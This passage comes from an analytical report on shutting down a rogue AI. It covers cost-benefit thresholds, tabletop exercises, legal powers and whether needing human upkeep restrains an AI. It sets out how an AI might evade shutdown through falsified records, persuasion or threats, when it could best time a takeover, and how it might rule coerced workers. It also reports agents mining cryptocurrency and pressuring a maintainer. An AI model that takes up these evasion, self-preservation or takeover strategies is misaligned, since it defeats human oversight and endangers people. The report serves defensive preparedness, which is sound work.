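Waiting for better evidence can therefore be a mistake even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose p is 10 percent on the first day, and the defenders would know after a month whether the threat is real. If they act at once, they pay $10 billion and prevent an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 trillion, or $800 billion, in damage. If they wait, they avoid paying for a false alarm. But if the threat is real, they pay $1 trillion for a 30 percent chance of preventing $10 trillion in damage, an average net gain of $2 trillion. Since the threat is real only one time in ten, waiting is worth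 $200 billion on average, compared with $790 billion for acting at once.

This doesn't justify closing a data center at every alert. If only one alert in a thousand is real, p is 0.1 percent, which is too low even for the first row of the table. But pausing a single test might cost only $1 million, which would be worthwhile if the chance of a real threat were above about one in eight million. This supports rules like OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

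The rule is harder to apply to the largest shutdowns, because both sides of the comparison include deaths and nobody can reliably put a dollar value on the end of human control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They argue for attention and preparation, not an immediate shutdown. In the example with s at 0.5, a 5 percent chance would justify a shutdown costing up to $250 billion.

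Gruetzemacher is more cautious about the most drastic measures. He wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before anyone shuts down power and production on a large scale, though he acknowledges this may not be available quickly. His rule of matching the response to the damage already done protects people from a blackout ordered in panic. But it would work badly against an AI that did little visible damage until it was ready, because the expected future loss would matter more than the damage so far.

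The people making the decision may also weigh the consequences differently. An official who orders a shutdown will be blamed for the outages. If the shutdown prevents the disaster, critics can say it would not have happened anyway. The official therefore has a reason to wait for more certainty than the rule requires.

### Doubt, persuasion and threats

An AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown could try to change any number in the calculation, and p may be the easiest. It could falsify records, make its activity look like a software fault, or leave signs that pointed to human hackers. The team at Alibaba first suspected an outside intruder when its own agent was mining cryptocurrency, although the agent had apparently not tried to frame anyone. While defenders investigate the wrong suspect, the AI also has more time to spread.

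An AI could use persuasion to make the shutdown seem more disruptive or the danger seem smaller. If it talks to millions of people, it could encourage them to complain, or it could give a worried manager good reasons to wait. An AI has already pressured a person without being told to, though on a small scale. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer recognized the attempt and refused.

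Threats work by raising C. An AI that controlled part of a power grid could threaten to damage it if anyone touched its servers. It could also claim to have hidden copies, which would make a shutdown seem pointless even if it had none. But a threat removes most of the doubt about whether the AI is hostile. In the example above, an AI that threatened people on the first day would raise p from 10 percent to nearly 100 and give them a strong reason to act. The AI would do better to avoid making threats until a shutdown was unlikely to work.

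### Officials rehearse the decision

RAND tested how people might respond to a rogue AI in Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. It ran the exercise four times in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were mostly analysts.

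In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate with people, and their motives were unknown.

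The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so the players in every run wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

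They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a suspect data center is also one of the cheapest steps against a rogue AI, so defenders may not need to establish who is to blame before doing it.

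In all four runs, the players wanted to disconnect critical infrastructure and shut down systems that might be infected. But they doubted the United States could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to reach the many companies that owned them, or how much harm the emergency measures would do. Once they knew an AI was responsible, they also wanted to attack it, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, they discussed how to guide the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

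The exercise suggests that officials would be willing to order shutdowns after a deadly attack. It is weaker evidence about what they would do earlier, when a shutdown would be less disruptive and the danger less obvious. By the time the players knew what they were facing, the AI had already spread around the world. They were also certain who the attacker was, whereas real officials might have to act on a guess. No player stood to lose a job, an election or a patient if the order was a mistake.

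*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an exercise that the think tank held in Washington in April 2025 to test an earlier stage of a crisis. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The players then received signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. They represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to decide what to believe and how strongly to respond. One player, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations.

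IST ran another exercise in June 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the two exercises that policymakers knew too little about what a loss of control could involve. They have since proposed a warning scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (people's means of control have failed). IST put the incidents of summer 2026 at level 2. Such a scale could help officials agree on how serious the evidence is, but they would still need to decide in advance what each level allows them to switch off.

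### Who can give the order

The host of an AI usually doesn't need a government order to switch off its own machines. Legal authority matters when the host refuses, doesn't believe the warning, or would have to cut off customers who could sue.

No US federal law is designed for switching off an AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a framework for AI, which leaves AI to be governed by state laws and general statutes. The Commerce Department used a general statute to stop access to Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass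 destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models or transferring them within the country. Such a rule controls who may receive or use a model, so it is poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI. An AI running secretly on its developer's own chips has no customer whose access could be cut off. If it copied itself abroad, that might count as an export, but an order to the developer would then come too late.

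The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government more direct power, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill covers loss of control, sabotage of a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

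However, the bill has a large gap because it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which helped inspire the bill, began in a test and came mostly from an unreleased model. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the attack might not qualify for a shutdown order. An AI that turned against its developer before release could fall into the same gap.

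A competing bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk to include an AI that evades its developer's control and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Under the bill, whether a model's safeguards are adequate would depend on how its benefits compare with its risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This resembles the calculation above, but it would be used to decide whether a model is safe enough to use.

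The European Commission can recall a general-purpose AI model only if it is on the EU market. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for such models mentions loss of control. A national government would probably still need its own emergency or criminal law to enter a data center and disconnect the machines.

British ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law that covers serious threats to human welfare, including disruption of energy and communications. It lets them quickly make regulations that allow officials to seize or destroy property. The regulations expire within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers must believe the need is urgent, which could be hard to establish on the first day of an ambiguous incident.

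China's authorities have broader powers. The Cybersecurity Law lets them restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Rules from 2023 also let regulators suspend public generative AI services that break the law, but exempt systems that a company only develops or uses internally. In practice, the government's influence over Chinese companies probably matters more than any one rule.

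None of these governments can order a shutdown in another country, so the RAND players wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before a crisis.

### Making a shutdown cheaper

Governments and companies can reduce the cost of a shutdown before they need one. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order drastic measures if they know that people can get through them. In the example with s at 0.5, cutting the cost of a large shutdown from $1 trillion to $200 billion would lower the required probability from 20 percent to 4 percent. Preparation could also discourage a hostile AI, because a threat to cut the power is credible only if the country could survive a week without it.

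Essential services could prepare by reducing their dependence on the machines most likely to run a rogue AI. A hospital, water company or payment system that could work without the large AI data centers would lose little if those centers closed. Businesses can also arrange a replacement for any model they rely on, because, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns, shutdown orders could disrupt companies that depend on the affected models. A second supplier would help only if it ran on different hardware, and it may not, because a few companies own most of the world's AI hardware.

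People would also need food, medicine and some power during a longer shutdown. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no government has acted on their work. He also wants spare capacity in the power system and stronger supply chains for medicine. He warns that cold countries could be especially vulnerable to a loss of natural gas in winter. These measures would also help in a war, a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, so they could be worth paying for even if no AI went rogue.

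Rehearsals can reveal problems that a written plan misses. Yandex had practiced losing one data center, and that practice helped only until it lost more than one. Defenders could practice disconnecting a real site, restoring essential services from backups, and reaching each other without the usual networks. Players in one of the RAND runs pointed out that a widespread AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends developing response procedures in advance.

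The procedures should settle who can order each kind of shutdown, on what evidence, and for how long. This authority could be abused. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic in June, since the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. If companies and the public see shutdown orders as political, they may resist a genuine one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

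The Kill Switch Act would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and require it to preserve the model's weights. Keeping them makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence, but it also means someone has to guard the weights.

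## Does needing human upkeep hold the AI back?

People may hesitate to switch off a rogue AI because they depend on the machines it runs on, but the AI also depends on people to repair those machines, power them and make new chips. The research group AI Impacts argues that needing people in this way gives even a hostile AI a strong reason to keep them alive.

The argument is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. With nobody to run the power plants or make spare parts, the grid would fail. The AI's chips, which AI Impacts expects to last five to seven years, would wear out with nobody to make new ones.

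AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI that expected to learn all these jobs itself would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. To be confident, it would have to practice, and people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals.

### Testing the argument

Hardly anyone disputes that AI needs people today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current population of AI systems. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, agrees, though the two disagree about almost everything else.

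Lee and Cotra differ on how quickly an AI could learn the jobs it depends on people to do. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable. She also expects future systems to be good at learning unfamiliar work by doing it badly at first and experimenting.

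The claim that an AI could not practice unnoticed looks weaker because companies are arranging the practice themselves. Cotra expects AI developers, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. An AI that ran a chip factory for its owner would gain the experience AI Impacts says it lacks, without giving anyone reason for alarm. AI Impacts does consider people asking an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, and calls that request obviously dangerous. Ordinary automation could produce the same ability through many requests that each seem harmless.

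The argument also depends on the AI caring whether it survives. AI Impacts thinks an AI with long-term goals would care, because it has to exist to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts accepts that there could be exceptions, since some people kill others and then themselves. An AI that expected its developer to delete it tomorrow might also take a gamble that it would otherwise refuse.

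Needing human upkeep would make it hard for the AI to kill everyone. Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns, also led a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reach the survivors, the AI would have to keep working after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that couldn't do this would fail to cause extinction. Such an AI could still kill billions of people.

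### How long the machines would last without repairs

An AI that lost its human workforce would have to learn their jobs before its hardware failed. The chips might last quite a while. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular three-year lifespan estimate to an anonymous source and cites better evidence against it. In the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, over 95 percent of the chips in the best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of the chips nearest the cold air were still working, as were more than 60 percent of those farthest from it.

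But a server also needs working power supplies, memory and network links. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If those rates apply to whole machines and nobody repairs any of them, the share still working would fall like this:

| Time without repairs | At 2 percent a month | At 5 percent a month |
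|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 54% |
| 3 years | 48% | 16% |
| 5 years | 30% | 5% |

These figures are probably pessimistic, because an AI could restart some failed machines remotely and keep using others that were only partly broken. It would also need spare hardware. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), based on two and a half years of errors in one large system, projects that big clusters need 5 to 20 percent extra hardware to cover failures.

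A small AI would need fewer chips, so hardware failures would interrupt it less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 56.6 hours as the longest average time between failures for a cluster of 3,000 chips. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of chips, a cluster of twenty would average nearly a year between failures.

Keeping people out of a data center can even help its servers last. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed data center full of dry nitrogen off the coast of Scotland and left it on the seafloor for two years. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the servers inside failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft had suspected that oxygen, humidity, temperature changes and technicians bumping into things all contribute to failures in ordinary data centers. It had designed the capsule to go up to five years without maintenance. If the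 same eightfold improvement applied to IBM's failure rates, 69 to 86 percent of the machines would still work after five years. But modern AI servers run hotter and have far more cabling than the ones in the capsule, and the capsule got its power from outside.

Power would probably fail well before the chips did. A large site would stop when the grid failed and its generators ran out of fuel. Twenty chips, which draw about 40 kilowatts with cooling, could run on roughly 500 solar panels and a large set of batteries. An AI without a repair crew would have reason to avoid training new models, because the swings in power use can damage a data center. During training, hundreds of thousands of chips can raise and lower their power use together within milliseconds. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that AI's power use sometimes spikes as much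 as 50 percent above a site's design capacity. The AI could therefore keep running on what it had but would struggle to improve itself.

The AI would also inherit many spare parts. A thousand copies of a large model would use only about 0.1% of the world's AI chips. Most of the rest would sit idle, and chips age slowly when switched off. But something would have to travel to the other data centers, remove the working parts and install them, which would limit how many the AI could use. A reader of the AI Impacts essay objected that it never tried to solve such problems from the AI's point of view and so missed obvious partial solutions, which seems fair. An AI with a few thousand capable robots might last for decades on salvaged parts, giving it time to learn how to make chips. An AI with no robots would probably fail within a few years.

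### What self-sufficiency would require

An AI population that merely uses existing hardware and power supplies is not self-sufficient. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems would have to repair their machines, run the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and construct buildings for the chips. The definition covers what AI actually runs as well as what it could run, so an AI population would not count as self-sufficient if people still built and maintained the power stations, however clever it was.

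Robots have begun to do some data center repair work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting, describes trials at Meta's sites in Iowa and Ohio. Two-armed robots have been practicing on network cables since June 2025, while other machines restart servers or reseat loose components. They are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots, which do an easier job, can get stuck on corners and cables, and their cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. One Meta worker thought that if the cable robots succeed, they could eventually take over up to 80 percent of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

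Microsoft's researchers have got further in the laboratory. *CRAFT*, a page on the company's robotics projects, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from the slightly older GB200 system. Another setup parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool on one arm while the other arm plugs in a component. Neither has to find its way to the fault or fetch the spare part, as a robot working alone would.

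There are also few robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. The supply of precision gears for their joints would currently limit output to about 500,000 a year. If robots suddenly became useful and demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This assumes that people run the factories, and making 10 million robots a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The projection excludes any speedup from robots building other robots.

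Lee worries more about how long each robot lasts. The number of working robots eventually settles at

annual production × working life in years.

Building ten million robots a year that each last five years would give a workforce of 50 million, which might be about enough to replace the people who sustain AI now. If each robot lasted only a week, as in Lee's example, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls robots, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks robots also lack good enough hands, and that making robots cheap and durable could take 10 to 20 years after the first fully capable prototype.

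| Work | Who does it in 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing data centers | Technicians, with a few supervised robots on trial | A Meta worker expects up to 80 percent of some jobs to go eventually |
| Making robots | Factories run by people | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is plausible if demand surges |
| Power, mining and transport | People using specialized machines | Lee expects people to keep the last 1 to 5 percent of such work for a long time |
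| Making chips | Specialists, mostly in Asia | Cotra expects AI to learn the work within about ten years, while Lee doubts it |
| All of it together | Tens of millions of people | Cotra: more likely than not by 2036. Lee: most likely decades later |

Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is possible within five years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still haven't. Commenters discussing *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a post about how fast an AI-run economy could grow, disagreed about the chip supply. One couldn't see why semiconductors would hold growth back, while another doubted that any amount of money could rapidly expand such a complex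 industry.

A breakthrough might also make the robot forecasts irrelevant. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work on tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology, that would not need today's factories. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some alternative but suspects it might take decades. This question accounts for a good part of their disagreement, and there is little evidence to settle it.

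### Taking control while people keep working

The AI Impacts argument gives an AI a good reason not to kill the people who maintain it, but the AI could still try to rule them. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work.

Human rulers have always depended on other people too. *Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of ways an AI without a body could act in the world, observes that a dictator can't invade another country alone. An AI could pay workers who don't know who employs them, trick others into thinking it is on their side, or blackmail people whose secrets it has stolen. It could also sell useful software, so that customers willingly supply the computers the AI runs on.

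AI Impacts argues that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries. This would be a serious obstacle if each person had to decide to serve an AI. But most already do the necessary work for a salary, often without knowing what it is for, and the AI would only need them to continue.

Workers who learned they were keeping the AI running could refuse to continue, which gives people power over an AI that has taken control but still needs them. But enough of them would have to stop at once, even though their own food, wages and electricity might depend on the same systems. An AI that relied on tens of millions of people could hardly watch or threaten them all. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, or a few hundred, it might manage with a small group of coerced people and willing helpers.

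Lee thinks it will probably be a long time before the number could fall that low, because people have to be on site to fix a mining machine in Chile or climb a telephone pole, and those jobs are scattered all over the world. But he agrees that the skill required could fall much sooner. He can imagine a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Workers guided this way would be easier to replace than chip engineers, so a strike by any one group of them would do the AI less harm.

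Taking control first would also solve the AI's testing problem. An AI that already controlled governments and companies could openly practice making chips and running power stations, and correct its mistakes while people kept everything going. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's project, makes the related point that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control. Needing human upkeep may therefore delay an AI from getting rid of people but do little to stop it from taking power.

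### When would an AI act?

A rogue AI that waits could become more capable, and more of its upkeep could be automated over time. But waiting also gives its developer more chances to discover it, retrain it or replace it with a newer model.

A simple model shows how these pressures compete. Suppose an AI that attacks now, in period 0, has a 0.2 chance of success. The chance rises by 0.1 each period until it reaches 0.9. Meanwhile, in every period that it waits, there is a fixed risk r that people stop it first. If it plans to attack in period t, its overall chance of success is

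(the smaller of 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.1t) × (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Period of attack | Chance if it gets to attack | Overall chance, 10% risk per period | Overall chance, 30% risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | **0.21** |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.9 | **0.43** | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

With a 10 percent risk of detection, the AI's best time to attack is period 7, narrowly ahead of period 6. With a 30 percent risk, it should attack in period 1, and with a risk above one in three, immediately. Better detection halves the AI's best chance of success, from 0.43 to 0.21, but also leads it to attack sooner.

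Good detection would also make failed attacks more common, and people might take them as a sign that things were getting worse. The patient AI has a 48 percent chance of reaching period 7, and its attack then fails only one time in ten, so the chance of a failed attack is about 5 percent. The hurried AI has a 70 percent chance of getting to attack and then usually fails, so its chance of a failed attack is 49 percent.

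The model's most important omission is the value to the AI of never attacking. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and continuing to work under human control 0.3. The patient AI would still attack, because its plan is worth 0.43, but the hurried one would not, because its plan is worth only 0.21. Defenders can therefore discourage an attack by raising the chance of catching the AI, or by giving it a better life if it cooperates. A developer that routinely deletes or retrains its models encourages an attack, since an AI that expects to lose everything gives up little by attacking.

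The model also gives every successful attack the same value. An AI that still needs people would gain much less from an attack that destroyed them than from one that left them working, so it would have a reason to wait longer or choose a less destructive plan. Defenders improve over time too, which could keep the AI's chances of success from rising at all. A real AI wouldn't know any of these numbers, and if it overrated its abilities, it would attack too soon.

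### Early failures or long concealment

People who think about this problem disagree about whether there would be a warning. Early rogue AIs might try to take over too soon, fail, and reveal the danger while people could still deal with it. AI Impacts' argument supports this possibility, because preparations to do without people would be easy to see, and so does Vermeer's finding that an AI would need several difficult abilities at once, including hiding its actions for long enough. Cotra also thinks a current model trying to take over would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency that people could watch for.

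The other possibility is that the AI would behave well until people could no longer stop it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people die suddenly, with no failed first attempt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a slower path. According to Rodriguez's summary of his views for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he expects countries and companies to build an economy run by superintelligent AI and robots because of the economic and military advantages. Unskilled workers might do some of the construction at first, with an AI coaching them through their phones. Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and human extinction to follow by default, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people. In this scenario, the AI would not need to attack early or secretly build robots, since people would be building them for it.

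Cotra's account of a takeover, in which agents hide inside an AI company and recruit its newer models, is an example of the second possibility. Both possibilities can also happen together. Weak or impatient systems could fail in public while a more capable one stayed quiet, and those failures might persuade people that they would always get a warning.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the idea that AI agents misbehave before they are good at hiding it. But those agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is weak evidence about when an AI seeking power would act. Attempts to obtain chips, money or control of robots, unrelated to an assigned task, would be much better evidence that such an AI would act early and fail. The evidence would be stronger still if these attempts grew more ambitious as models improved and people kept catching them.

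If an AI were hiding its activity, visible misbehavior would decline, while records it couldn't edit, such as power readings or counts of data leaving a site, would show activity that nobody could explain. Investigators might also find that a model that had seemed well behaved had been running something in secret for months. A year without visible misbehavior or such discoveries would be evidence against early failures, but it would barely help to distinguish a hidden rogue AI from a safe one.

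Defenders can measure how much AI systems still depend on people without knowing what any AI intends. Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production, estimate how many people could stop work without affecting the AI systems, and track how that number changes. Lee would track humanoid robots' sales, cost and breakdown rates. If the number of people needed fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, a refusal to work would no longer threaten an AI much, even if every AI had behaved perfectly until then.
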